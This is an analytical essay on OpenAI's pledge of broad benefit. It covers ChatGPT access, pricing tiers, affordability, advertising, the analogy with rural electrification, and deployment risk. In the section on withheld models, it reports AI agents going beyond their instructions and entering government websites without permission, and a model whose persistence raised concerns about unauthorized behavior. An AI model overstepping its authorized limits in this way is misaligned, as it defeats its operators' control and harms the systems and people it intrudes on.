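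The people who valued AI most were mainly heavy users. Regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users, and using AI at work added about $9. Having a college degree made no significant difference and income was only weakly linked to valuation, so the people who gain most aren't simply the rich and educated. Collis's research on ten older digital goods also gives OpenAI some support. Across countries, valuations rose by only about 0.68% for each 1% rise in GDP per person, so users in poorer countries gained more relative to their incomes. In dollars, however, the United States received more than half of the $2.5 trillion total.

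All of the AI valuations come from survey answers, not real purchases, which could bias them in either direction. Collis reports that when people stood to give up Facebook in exchange for real money, they valued it at 3.5 times what they had said in hypothetical surveys.

More seriously, the method misses how other people's use of AI affects a person. A copywriter might demand $200 to give up AI for a month because all her competitors have it, even if she earned more before any of them had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their account of welfare is incomplete and leaves out spillovers such as addiction and lost expertise.

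OpenAI can't take credit for the whole surplus either. The survey question covered all AI tools, the average respondent used 2.6 of them, and ChatGPT users did not value AI significantly more than users of rival products did. Many would presumably switch if ChatGPT disappeared or became expensive. That is good for users, but it means their gains depend on competition as well as on OpenAI's generosity. The economic argument is strong evidence that users as a group gain more than the sellers earn, but much weaker evidence that the gains are widely shared.

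### Would capable users disperse power?

OpenAI's political argument is that wide access keeps the power of AGI from being concentrated in a few hands. Altman and Pachocki write that societies are fragile when power is concentrated and "more resilient, adaptable, and free" when it is widely shared.

The argument is plausible for many ordinary kinds of power. A landlord with a lawyer has less of an advantage over a tenant without one if the tenant can get competent legal advice for free. Similarly, an entrepreneur who can't afford staff could compete with one who can if AI did the work. Lichtenberg's *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (2026) reports that, at a conference in March 2026, Altman described entrepreneurs in India trying to build "zero person" startups, in which AI writes the software, handles the legal work and supports the customers.

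For access to disperse power, however, ordinary people need AI that is close to the best in use, and enough of it. Two people can have the same model while one asks it a few questions a day and the other runs 100,000 copies around the clock. Altman said at the conference that new startups were spending their capital on computing power instead of large staffs. In that world, money would still buy an advantage, through processors rather than employees. Altman's earlier idea of a compute budget for everyone on Earth would address this problem, which a free account with a message limit reduces only slightly.

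Altman raised a harder problem at the same event. He said capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that balance changes if people can't "outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. Workers have had bargaining power because employers needed them. Giving each worker an AI makes workers more capable, but it doesn't make employers need them again if employers can run the same AI without them. Altman said he didn't think anyone knew what to do about this.

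Access can also strengthen people who already have too much power. OpenAI lists censorship, surveillance and personalized propaganda among the ways people could misuse AI, and warns that authoritarian regimes could pull ahead of democracies if they use AGI more effectively. AI may make both a dissident and the police watching him more capable, but the police have more data, more computers and the power to arrest him.

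Wide access to ChatGPT does a lot to even out advantages that come from expertise, such as knowing the law or being able to program. It does much less to even out advantages that come from money, computing power or control of a state, and it does not reduce OpenAI's power over its own service. The Charter's provision on undue concentration of power applies mainly to these other sources of power.

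### What does gradual release teach?

The safety argument for iterative deployment also supports access. In his 2023 essay on AGI, Altman argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan in isolation. Releasing a series of gradually stronger systems would let people experience the benefits and harms, give governments time to regulate, and allow society to work out what it wants while the stakes are still low. OpenAI adds that real use exposes faults and misuse that laboratory tests miss, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

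A large audience helps reveal rare faults. If a chatbot gives a dangerously wrong answer once in every million conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of producing at least one such answer, while a service that handles a billion conversations will produce about 1,000. Some social effects, such as changes in how students learn or how companies hire, may appear only when many people use a system at once.

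Altman and Pachocki compare the process to the spread of the car. They say cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driver's licenses, crash testing and roads around them. Some of these limit access. A license restricts who may drive, and a crash test can show that a model is unsafe before anyone buys it. Societies also learned from crashes partly because a single crash kills at most a few people and leaves everyone else able to respond.

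Learning by release therefore assumes that early mistakes will be survivable and that today's lessons will carry over to later systems. OpenAI admits that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubted both assumptions when he commented on a draft of Altman's 2023 essay. He expected sharp jumps in AI's abilities that gradual release would not smooth out. He also thought experience with weak systems would help little with problems humanity gets only one chance to solve.

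OpenAI recognizes that people judged the release of ChatGPT, which it calls a "Rorschach test" for the field, by how they expected AI to progress. Those who expected continuous progress saw an opportunity to learn, while those who expected a sudden jump saw a setback for safety. The record so far supports OpenAI on one point, since GPT-2 did not cause the harm the company had feared. But having been right about a weak model is little evidence that it would be safe to release one that could help someone design a virus. Popular releases can also attract investment and rivals, which speeds up development and gives society less time to adapt.

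Even if OpenAI is right about continuous progress, its argument mainly supports gradual release. In 2020, OpenAI learned from giving a small group of approved developers access to the GPT-3 API, far fewer people than now use ChatGPT. A company could learn a good deal by releasing its systems step by step to paying customers, without offering anything for free. Mass access does teach the company more, because it reveals rare faults and social effects, but that knowledge doesn't compensate the people who were harmed.

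### Is AI like electricity?

Altman and Pachocki open their 2026 plan with electricity arriving in a rural American town in the 1920s. Before that, people hauled water, washed clothes by hand and stopped much of their work at sunset. Afterward they had electric light, pumps, refrigerators and radios. The two men concede that many benefits came unevenly, but write that ordinary life changed "as access spread". Altman made a similar comparison three months earlier, at the March conference, where he said OpenAI wanted to "flood the world with intelligence". According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, he imagined intelligence as a utility that people would "buy from us on a meter".

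The analogy with electricity is useful for thinking about timing. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but that electricity did not overtake steam until around 1920 and the change was not complete until the 1940s. Small gains from AI in its first years would therefore not rule out large ones later.

The electricity analogy is less helpful on how access spreads. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) reports that only 3.2% of American farms had electricity in 1925 and 10% in 1930. The figure was still 10.9% in 1935, more than half a century after the first central power station opened. By contrast, nearly nine in ten urban and rural nonfarm households had electricity by 1930.

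Engineering limits and lack of interest don't explain the delay. By 1915, engineers knew how to transmit power 100 miles, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, a history by the US Rural Electrification Administration. In the 1920s, the power industry largely financed an experiment that ran a six-mile line to 20 farms near Red Wing, Minnesota. The farmers' operating costs fell as they spent more on electricity.

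The main obstacle to bringing electricity to farms was money. Farms were far apart, and power companies usually asked farmers to pay $2,000 to $3,000 per mile to build the line, then charged them more for power than city customers. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) to finance rural lines. A committee of power companies told the agency that very few farms with a major need for electricity lacked it, though 89% of farms had no service. The companies offered to use the agency's entire $100 million budget, but their plan fell short of the wide coverage the government wanted, and the REA turned it down.

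Congress told the REA in 1936 to give preference to public bodies and nonprofit groups, and 90% of its loans went to cooperatives owned by the farmers they served. A farmer typically paid $5 to join. Under the model law the REA wrote for the states, each member had one vote in choosing the board (Econ Focus, *Electrifying Rural America*, 2020). A typical cooperative borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers.

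The loans ran for 25 years at about 3% interest, when similar private loans cost about 6%. Kitchens and Fishback put the subsidy at 18 to 26% of the value of the loans, judged by the risk at the time, but borrowers repaid nearly everything and the final cost to taxpayers was low. REA engineers also cut the cost of a mile of line from about $2,000 to $850. The agency lent money for wiring and appliances too, since a power line is of little use to a family that can't afford a pump or a lamp. Econ Focus cites economists who compared the program with electrification efforts in countries that did not offer this credit and found that the credit was crucial to the program's success.

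By 1940, lines built with REA loans connected more than 956,000 farms, and by 1950 over 90% of American farms had electricity. Kitchens and Fishback found that the loans raised crop output and helped keep farmland from losing value, but had much smaller effects on the rest of the local economy in the 1930s. The longer-term effects may have been wider, since counties that got power early through the REA were still richer and more populous in 2000, according to the magazine Asterisk.

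Some historians think this account gives the government too much credit. Hirsh, in *Powering American Farms* (2022), argues that private firms connected more farms than the REA did until 1950. Glaser (2023), reviewing the book, is persuaded that power companies and universities did more of the groundwork than people usually recognize. Cater (2023), in another review, largely agrees but thinks Hirsh too often takes the companies at their word. He notes that they spent very little on rural lines before 1935, and that a strong movement for publicly owned power had pushed them to consider farmers at all.

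Private companies did much of the wiring after 1935, but some of it was a response to competitors that public loans had created. In the program's early years, private companies added some 400,000 customers while the REA signed up about 250,000, according to Time's *POWER*. The REA's head complained that the companies had won many of these customers by putting up lines overnight to take the best territory from planned cooperatives. Asterisk describes "spite lines" that companies ran to a few wealthy farmers because, in most states, a cooperative could not operate where a private company already supplied power.

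Bringing electricity to farms thus took more than a product to sell. Private utilities generated most of the power, and the cooperatives bought it wholesale. But public credit and customer ownership brought it to people whom companies had judged unprofitable to serve, and pushed those companies to serve more of them. The history of cities better supports OpenAI's view that access shares the benefits. Most urban households had electricity before the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) existed, and they benefited from it without owning a share of the power company, although state commissions supervised private utilities.

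AI has been much easier to distribute than electricity was. OpenAI's users already had phones or computers and an internet connection, so it did not have to build a line to anyone's house, and it reached a billion people in less than four years. Commercial supply has served those people, as it did in American cities. The farm example is more relevant to people who lack a connection, a device or the skills to use one, and to services that cost too much to give away. It also offers a different model of distribution, in which customers own the supplier and elect its board. Altman's metered utility would supply people with AI without giving them that ownership or vote.

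### When access is the danger

Unlike a household electricity connection, a sufficiently capable AI model might help someone start an epidemic. Altman himself writes in his 2026 principles that extremely capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. The risk then grows with the number of users. Suppose that one person in 100 million would try to cause a catastrophe with such a model in a given year. A billion users would make about ten attempts a year, while 1,000 randomly chosen users would make one attempt in 100,000 years on average. Vetting those 1,000 users carefully would lower the risk further. A billion users would also include far more people working on defenses, but that does little to offset the risk if a single attack can kill millions.

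Commenting on the sentence in Altman's draft about sharing the benefits, access and governance of AGI, Soares fully supported sharing the benefits but had serious doubts about the other two. He thought the first AGI systems might be powerful enough to give whoever controlled them a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and he compared giving everyone equal access to putting a nuclear bomb in every household. But he thought similar access for everyone would be critical in the long run, once the period of acute danger had passed.

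OpenAI presents use as the way to spread the benefits, whereas Soares thinks wide use of dangerous systems could destroy the benefits before anyone receives them. As with the drug-discovery tool that Seger and colleagues described, a small group might do the most good by running such a system and sharing the results. But he opposed letting a few people exert personal control over the world, preferred that governments do any secret defensive work, and thought the wishes of all humans should count in deciding how superintelligence shapes the future. The weakest part of his position is that he did not explain how the public could make sure a small group acted on those wishes.

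Altman published the sentence unchanged. OpenAI's later statements contain the reply that concentrated control is itself one of the main dangers. A group that keeps AGI to itself for safety has a great deal of power and may find reasons to hold on to that power after the danger has passed. Altman also wrote in 2026 that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. Society needs to build defenses that work against any pathogen and quickly use AI to repair weaknesses in widely used software and critical infrastructure. People can't build such defenses against AI abilities they have never seen, and many who would build them work outside the labs.

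The reply is stronger for software than for disease. A programmer who finds a flaw with AI's help can publish a fix that protects everyone who installs it. Vaccines and better ventilation take much longer to reach people, and a new pathogen could spread in the meantime. Even for software, defenders may need the model before attackers get it, which is a reason to give it to some people first. Altman's argument that outsiders must help build defenses supports access for hospitals, security researchers and governments more clearly than access for everyone.

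Altman wrote that OpenAI can imagine periods when it would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He said the company will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax limits as evidence accumulates. He did not say how much danger would justify a restriction, who besides OpenAI would decide, or how long a restriction could last. Without those details, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a restriction was for safety or for commercial gain.

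OpenAI writes in its statement on safety that if a model's risks become unacceptable, it may limit the model to trusted users or release "technologies developed by the AI rather than the AI itself". Releasing only the technologies would return OpenAI to what Altman said was its original plan for spreading benefits, which was to use AI to make things for the world. The more dangerous the most capable systems turn out to be, the more OpenAI will depend on that plan to keep its pledge of broad benefits.

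## What do free and cheap accounts provide, and who pays?

Most people who use OpenAI's products have free accounts, so the case for reading the pledge as mass access depends largely on what those accounts provide. In late 2026, free users can send unlimited messages to a model that handles everyday questions well. OpenAI reserves its strongest models for paying users, and a few of them for organizations it has approved.

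### What each plan includes

OpenAI calls its current models Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra, from the cheapest to the most capable. The number before the name is the generation, so GPT-6 Luna is the cheapest model of the GPT-6 family.

In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for free users and removed the limit on their text chats. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) presents this change as a step toward "more abundant intelligence". Free users also got a "Think" button, which gives the same model more time on a hard question. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, they can search the web, upload files and create images, but files, images, voice and data analysis each have their own limits. A long text conversation also eventually reaches its maximum length, and the user has to start another.

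On October 7, OpenAI announced that free users would move to GPT-6 Luna starting the next day (News Wire, *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand*, 2026). OpenAI's help pages still listed GPT-5.6 Luna at the end of the month. The GPT-6 models did worse on some of OpenAI's safety tests for teenagers.

Luna is much better than the word "budget" suggests. In OpenAI's tests on financial, medical and legal questions that call for factual detail, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who wants to understand a lease or a blood test therefore loses fairly little by not paying.

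The cheapest subscription, Go, costs $8 a month in the United States. When OpenAI launched it there in January 2026, its main attraction was that it allowed ten times as many messages as the free plan. Free users now have unlimited text chats too, and both plans use the same model. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, Go subscribers get more images, file uploads and data analysis, and ChatGPT can take more of a conversation into account.

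The cheapest plan with a better model is Plus, at $20 a month. The prices and models below come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and from the pages on the cheaper plans.

| Plan | US price per month | Best model in ordinary chats | What else the plan provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Luna | Unlimited text; limited files, images, voice and data analysis |
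| Go | $8 | Luna | Higher limits on files, images and data analysis |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | Longer thinking; Astra in the Work and Codex tools |
| Pro 100 | $100 | GPT-6 Astra | The longest thinking; a weekly allowance of the top models |
| Pro 200 | $200 | GPT-6 Astra | A larger allowance |
| Pro 500 | $500 | GPT-6 Astra | The largest allowance and a very fast mode |

ChatGPT Work is for long professional tasks, and Codex is for programming. Free and Go users can run the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex. OpenAI launched its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17 for Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of Work and Codex, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

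Even expensive plans have limits because OpenAI is short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new $200 subscriptions in September to save capacity for existing customers. It later reopened the plan at the same price with a smaller usage allowance, which it attributed to its models being more efficient.

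Developers and businesses can instead pay by the token, a short piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They pay a higher rate for the text a model produces (output) than for the text they send it (input). The API rates for GPT-6.2 Astra are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

### What a subscription costs in a poor country

Twenty dollars is a small expense for most Americans and a large one for most people in India. According to World Bank figures for 2024, GDP per person was about $86,000 in the United States (roughly $7,170 a month) and about $2,700 in India (roughly $225 a month).

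| Plan at its US price | Share of monthly GDP per person, United States | Share of monthly GDP per person, India |
|---|---|---|
| Go, $8 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Plus, $20 | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| Pro 100, $100 | 1.4% | 44% |
| Pro 500, $500 | 7.0% | 222% |

An American who gave up the same share of income as an Indian Plus subscriber would pay about $640 a month. The real burden is heavier than the table shows, because GDP includes company profits and government spending, and high earners pull up the average. A typical Indian household has much less than $225 a month per member.

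OpenAI has responded with local prices and free offers. It launched Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, then about $4.50, or 2% of monthly GDP per person. That November it began giving a free year of Go to people in India who signed up during a promotional period. But Go now runs on the same model as the free plan, so discounting it gives people more images and files without narrowing the gap in ability. A 2026 offer gives students who verify their status four free months of Plus, which temporarily narrows that gap.

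For anyone who can't afford $20, access to OpenAI's models mostly means Luna. The free plan matters most in these places, and unlimited text is worth more there than any subscription discount OpenAI has offered.

### Who covers the cost of free use?

Every free answer costs OpenAI money because it takes time on expensive chips. OpenAI's business rates give a rough idea of how much. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it charges enterprise customers $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.

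Suppose a free user sends ten messages a day, and each takes 1,000 input tokens and produces 500 output tokens. Over a 30-day month, the 300,000 input tokens would cost 6 cents and the 150,000 output tokens would cost 18 cents, for a total of 24 cents. Web searches could easily cost more than the text. At OpenAI's rate of $10 per 1,000 searches, a search for every fifth message would add 60 cents, bringing the monthly total to 84 cents.

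A billion such users would cost about $10 billion a year. OpenAI's real cost is lower if it profits from its business rates, but the estimate leaves out images, voice, staff and the training of new models. The same text from GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $8.40 per user each month, even without any searches, or about $100 billion a year for a billion users, which largely explains why free accounts run on Luna.

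Subscribers and business customers pay part of the cost. One $20 Plus subscription would cover the text and searches of about 24 of these free users if the subscriber didn't use ChatGPT at all. Businesses on token-based enterprise agreements pay even for the quick everyday answers that free users get without limit.

Investors pay for much of the expansion. In his 2026 principles, Altman concedes that it looks "weird" to buy "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and attributes this to OpenAI's belief in universal prosperity. The investors expect to earn their money back, either from later customers or by selling their shares at a higher price. Today's generous free plan may therefore be partly an introductory offer. OpenAI tells users that the free plan's default model and limits "can change over time", and the Charter sets no minimum that would prevent a cut.

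Advertisers began to contribute in 2026. When Altman said in 2024 that he was proud to offer OpenAI's best model without ads, he was describing the product of the time and made no promise about the future. In January 2026 the company announced a test of advertising on the free and Go plans in the United States, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised that:

- ads would carry a label and appear separately from answers;
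- advertisers would not influence what ChatGPT says;
- OpenAI would not sell users' data to advertisers or show them conversations;
- Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise accounts would stay free of ads.

Ads may now appear on the free plan in certain countries. OpenAI included the Go plan in its January announcement, but its help page mentions only that tests on Go "may start" in the future.

Advertising could make free access far more secure, because OpenAI would have a commercial reason to keep it. If the user in the example saw one ad for every ten messages and advertisers paid 2 cents per ad, the ads would bring in 60 cents a month. That would more than cover the cost of the text replies, but not the cost of the searches too. However, advertisers pay most to reach people with money to spend. Ads might cover the cost of serving a free user in Zurich, while one in rural Bihar would still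 depend on a subsidy. If ads funded the service, OpenAI would therefore have the weakest reason to serve the people it most needs to reach to fulfil its promise to all humanity.

Ads also give OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations. An extra message from a flat-rate subscriber only costs OpenAI money, but with ads it can also bring in revenue. A chatbot that resolves a problem in one answer shows fewer ads than one that takes five. OpenAI promised in January not to optimize ChatGPT for time spent, but its incentive to do so will grow as ads make up a larger share of its revenue.

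Users also contribute their conversations, which OpenAI may use to improve its models unless they opt out. With a billion people using ChatGPT, these conversations are valuable evidence of what people want from AI and where it fails.

### Is AI getting cheaper?

Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on the price in question. Over the past year, the price of a token, the price of a fixed level of ability and the price of the best model have moved very differently, and only one has fallen as fast as the most optimistic accounts of access suggest.

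Token prices are the easiest to find. The December 2025 rates below come from TestingCatalog, a site that tracks AI products. The GPT-6 rates come from OpenAI, and the GPT-6.2 rates from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
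| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | $21 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

The price per token isn't enough to predict what a task will cost, because models use very different numbers of tokens. When a customer asks a model to reason for longer, the bill grows even though the price per token stays the same.

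A bill can rise even when the listed price per token falls. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gives an anecdotal example from his practice of asking each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. With the newer model, the cost of the drawing fell from about 18 cents to 12 cents at high effort, but rose from 63 cents to 89 cents at maximum effort because the model used more tokens.

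The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of a fixed level of AI ability, measured by the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, has been falling about 13-fold a year.

OpenAI's own releases show the same trend. GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on an evaluation called LifeVal at about one-seventh of the cost, about two months after Astra came out. If costs fell 13-fold a year, work that costs $200 today would cost about $15 in a year and a little over $1 in two years. This trend is the strongest economic evidence for the access reading, because if it holds, even a very limited free plan will soon include what only the rich can buy today.

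The best model available has not become cheaper at anything like that rate. In December 2025, the standard GPT-5.2 cost developers $14 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, the current top model, costs $40. It is fairer to compare Astra with GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest version on sale that December, and on that comparison the output price has fallen by about three-quarters. The most expensive ChatGPT plan has risen from $200 to $500 a month.

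Competition probably does more than costs to keep down the price of the best model. Willison points out that GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same per token as Claude Fable 5.2, the flagship of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and that both companies cut their prices by 20% from the same starting point. If one company pulled far ahead, it could charge much more for the best model even as older abilities became almost free.

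These differences matter for Altman's picture of intelligence as a utility that people buy on a meter, as API customers already do. Everyone pays the same rate, which is fair in one sense, but a hard problem takes far more tokens than an easy one. At the rates above, a task with 50,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs one and a half cents on GPT-6 Luna and $1.20 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Running 1,000 such tasks a month on Astra would cost $1,200. Free chat is not metered, so OpenAI now gives away light use of its cheapest model while charging by volume for heavy use of its strongest.

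### Does the public get the AI that matters most?

A person with a free account can be using AI that is a year or more behind the best in existence, while OpenAI's staff can have better models than anyone else. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it gave the model first to selected organizations and then, over the following days, to paying subscribers and developers, but not to free users. The model had scored 98% on a very hard mathematics benchmark and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to attack software.

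Before OpenAI releases a model, only OpenAI can use it. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Some private use is unavoidable because testing a model requires running it. But staff can also use an unreleased model for programming and research, and one of OpenAI's stated goals is an automated AI researcher. A model that speeds up the design of its successor may be worth more inside the company than anywhere else.

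OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

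OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks after the decision. The delay for the public was therefore short, and it didn't directly affect free users, whose plan doesn't include Astra. The episode is good evidence that the company will give up sales for safety. However, delaying a launch to protect outsiders from a risky model can also lengthen the time in which only OpenAI has it, unless the company restricts its own use as well. The training pause restricted OpenAI too, so it is a better safeguard against concentrated power than a delayed launch alone.

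#### Models that require approval

Some of OpenAI's released models are open only to customers it has vetted. Its Daybreak program offers AI for cybersecurity, and the more specialized of the program's two models, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval. GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences, is for approved organizations. The newest version costs enterprise customers $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, more than any OpenAI model now generally available.

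Both fields call for caution because knowledge that helps someone repair software or develop a vaccine can also help an attacker. OpenAI also restricts dangerous requests within its ordinary models. It introduced stricter cyber safeguards with GPT-6.2 and acknowledged that they might hinder some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

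GPT-Rosalind resembles the drug-discovery tool that Seger and colleagues described. Whether a patient benefits from a medicine that GPT-Rosalind helped discover depends on the medicine's price and her health system, and a ChatGPT account changes neither. In drug discovery, OpenAI's contribution to broad benefit depends much more on which laboratories it approves, and what they do with their discoveries, than on how many people use its chatbot. A rule that favors large enterprise customers could exclude a small public laboratory working on a disease that mainly affects poor people.

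OpenAI also requires approval for a version of Astra configured for legal work. Danger explains this restriction less easily, because the risk of mass harm from legal work is hard to see. Besides safety, approval can serve commercial purposes, such as testing a product with a few large clients.

#### Useful AI or the most powerful AI?

In April 2026 OpenAI tried to define the access everyone should have. Its paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a new social contract for a time of superintelligence, modeled on the reforms that followed industrialization in the United States. Gardels quotes it at length in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* and recommends taking it seriously, but warns that any company's proposals are likely to serve its own interests.

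One of the paper's three principles is to "democratize access and agency". OpenAI writes that some systems may need safety controls as they become more capable, and that broad participation in the economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models". It says people should have AI that is useful and affordable, protects their privacy and gives them more power over their own lives. To keep wealth and control from becoming concentrated, the company adds, AI has to give people in every country a real say in politics and markets as well as in their jobs.

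Later that month, Altman set the goal of putting "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible and wrote of giving everyone easy-to-use systems "with a lot of compute power". This is compatible with the earlier statement if "truly general" means able to do most kinds of work, without being the strongest system in existence. It still sets a much higher standard. An account with Luna could be enough to meet the earlier one, but this one would require giving everyone an AI that could do most valuable work and enough computing power to run it for hours, which is much more than a free account now provides.

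Safety justifies part of this gap. The risk that someone could use AI to design a pathogen is a good reason to vet the users of GPT-Rosalind, and it would be a good reason to keep a more dangerous model from the public altogether. But safety doesn't justify the gap between Free and Plus, because anyone with $20 can use Astra in Codex. A payment card makes a customer a little easier to trace, but it doesn't show that they have good intentions. OpenAI keeps Astra from free users mainly because it costs too much to give away.

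A gap that comes from cost should close on its own as prices fall. The text in the earlier example would cost $8.40 a month on GPT-6.2 Astra and 24 cents on GPT-5.6 Luna. If the price of Astra's level of ability falls 13-fold a year, the $8.40 will drop to 24 cents in about 17 months. Free users could then have a model as good as today's best by the spring of 2028, at no greater cost to OpenAI than now.

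A 17-month delay matters more when people are competing with each other. A parent who wants to understand a child's diagnosis only needs a good enough answer, and it does her no harm if someone else has a better model. But a small law office that has only Luna may do better work than it did in 2024 and still lose more cases if its opponents can run Astra on every document. People also compete in job markets, investing and elections. OpenAI's claim that people can do without the most powerful models is therefore convincing for health, learning and everyday advice, but much less so for the influence in markets and politics that the company promises them in the same paper.

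## Who uses ChatGPT, who is left out, and what do users gain?

As of late 2026, about one person in seven uses ChatGPT in a given week, and more than nine in ten of those users pay nothing. Researchers have good data on who these users are and what they ask for, but much less on whether ChatGPT makes them better off.

### How large is the audience?

OpenAI publishes a new total every few months, and the totals do not all count the same thing.

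| Date | OpenAI's figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 700 million | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| July 2026 | Over 1 billion | "Active users" of all OpenAI products |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users |

The July 2026 figure covered ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI had hoped to pass a billion earlier in the year but faced stronger competition. OpenAI published the 1.2 billion figure in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) on September 29 and repeated it in December.

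The world has about 8.3 billion people, so 1.2 billion weekly users would be 14.5% of them. In December OpenAI also announced more than 100 million paying subscribers. That is about 8% of weekly users and 1.2% of the world's population, which leaves about 1.1 billion people using ChatGPT for free. The subscriber total includes business plans, while the 50 million that OpenAI reported in February did not (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The new total therefore counts an accountant whose employer buys her a subscription, even if she would never have paid for one herself.

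OpenAI counts accounts and devices because it can't observe people directly. Someone who uses a personal account and a work account in the same week can be counted twice, as can someone who uses ChatGPT on a library computer without logging in and then opens the app at home. A family that shares one login, though, counts as a single user. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the overlap, but in August 2026 it wrote that ChatGPT "is used by 1 billion people", as though accounts and people were the same. The difference is probably too small to change the overall picture. If one user in ten had a second active account, 1.2 billion accounts would belong to about 1.09 billion people, or 13% of humanity.

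In its research on adoption, OpenAI counts anyone who has sent a message in the past seven days as an active user, so someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who runs a business through ChatGPT. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million active users sent 18 billion messages a week, an average of about 26 each, but that average could still include many people who hardly used the service.

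### What do people use it for?

OpenAI's own records are the largest source on what people do with ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.58 million messages sent from May 2024 to mid-2025. The messages were drawn at random from logged-in adults on consumer plans, as *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes. Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and one, David Deming, is an economist at Harvard. A language model sorted the messages, without anyone reading them, by topic, by whether they were for paid work, and by whether the user was asking for information, asking for something to be done, or expressing a thought or feeling.

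Most ChatGPT messages were unrelated to paid work. Their share rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year, although the number of work messages also grew. Practical guidance (such as how to fix a tap or plan a workout) and writing each made up about 28% of messages, requests for information 21%, and programming a small share. In OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were "asking", 40% "doing" and 11% "expressing".

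These results partly support OpenAI, since studies of wages and productivity would miss most of what people get from ChatGPT, which comes from unpaid activities at home. But use at work was more common among educated people in highly paid professions, so the uses most likely to raise someone's income were concentrated among people who already earned well.

The gender mix of ChatGPT's users has changed a great deal since 2022. Around 80% of the earliest users had typically masculine first names. Typically feminine names made up 37% of classifiable names in January 2024 and 52% by July 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users with such names now account for most use worldwide. The balance varies widely by country. Judging by names, women send considerably more messages than men in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, while men's lead is largest in Pakistan,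 Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. OpenAI leaves out names it can't classify, as well as whole countries where at least half of users have such names.

Users also tend to be young. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of the messages in the 2025 study, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). But OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose in nearly every country over the previous year, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia.

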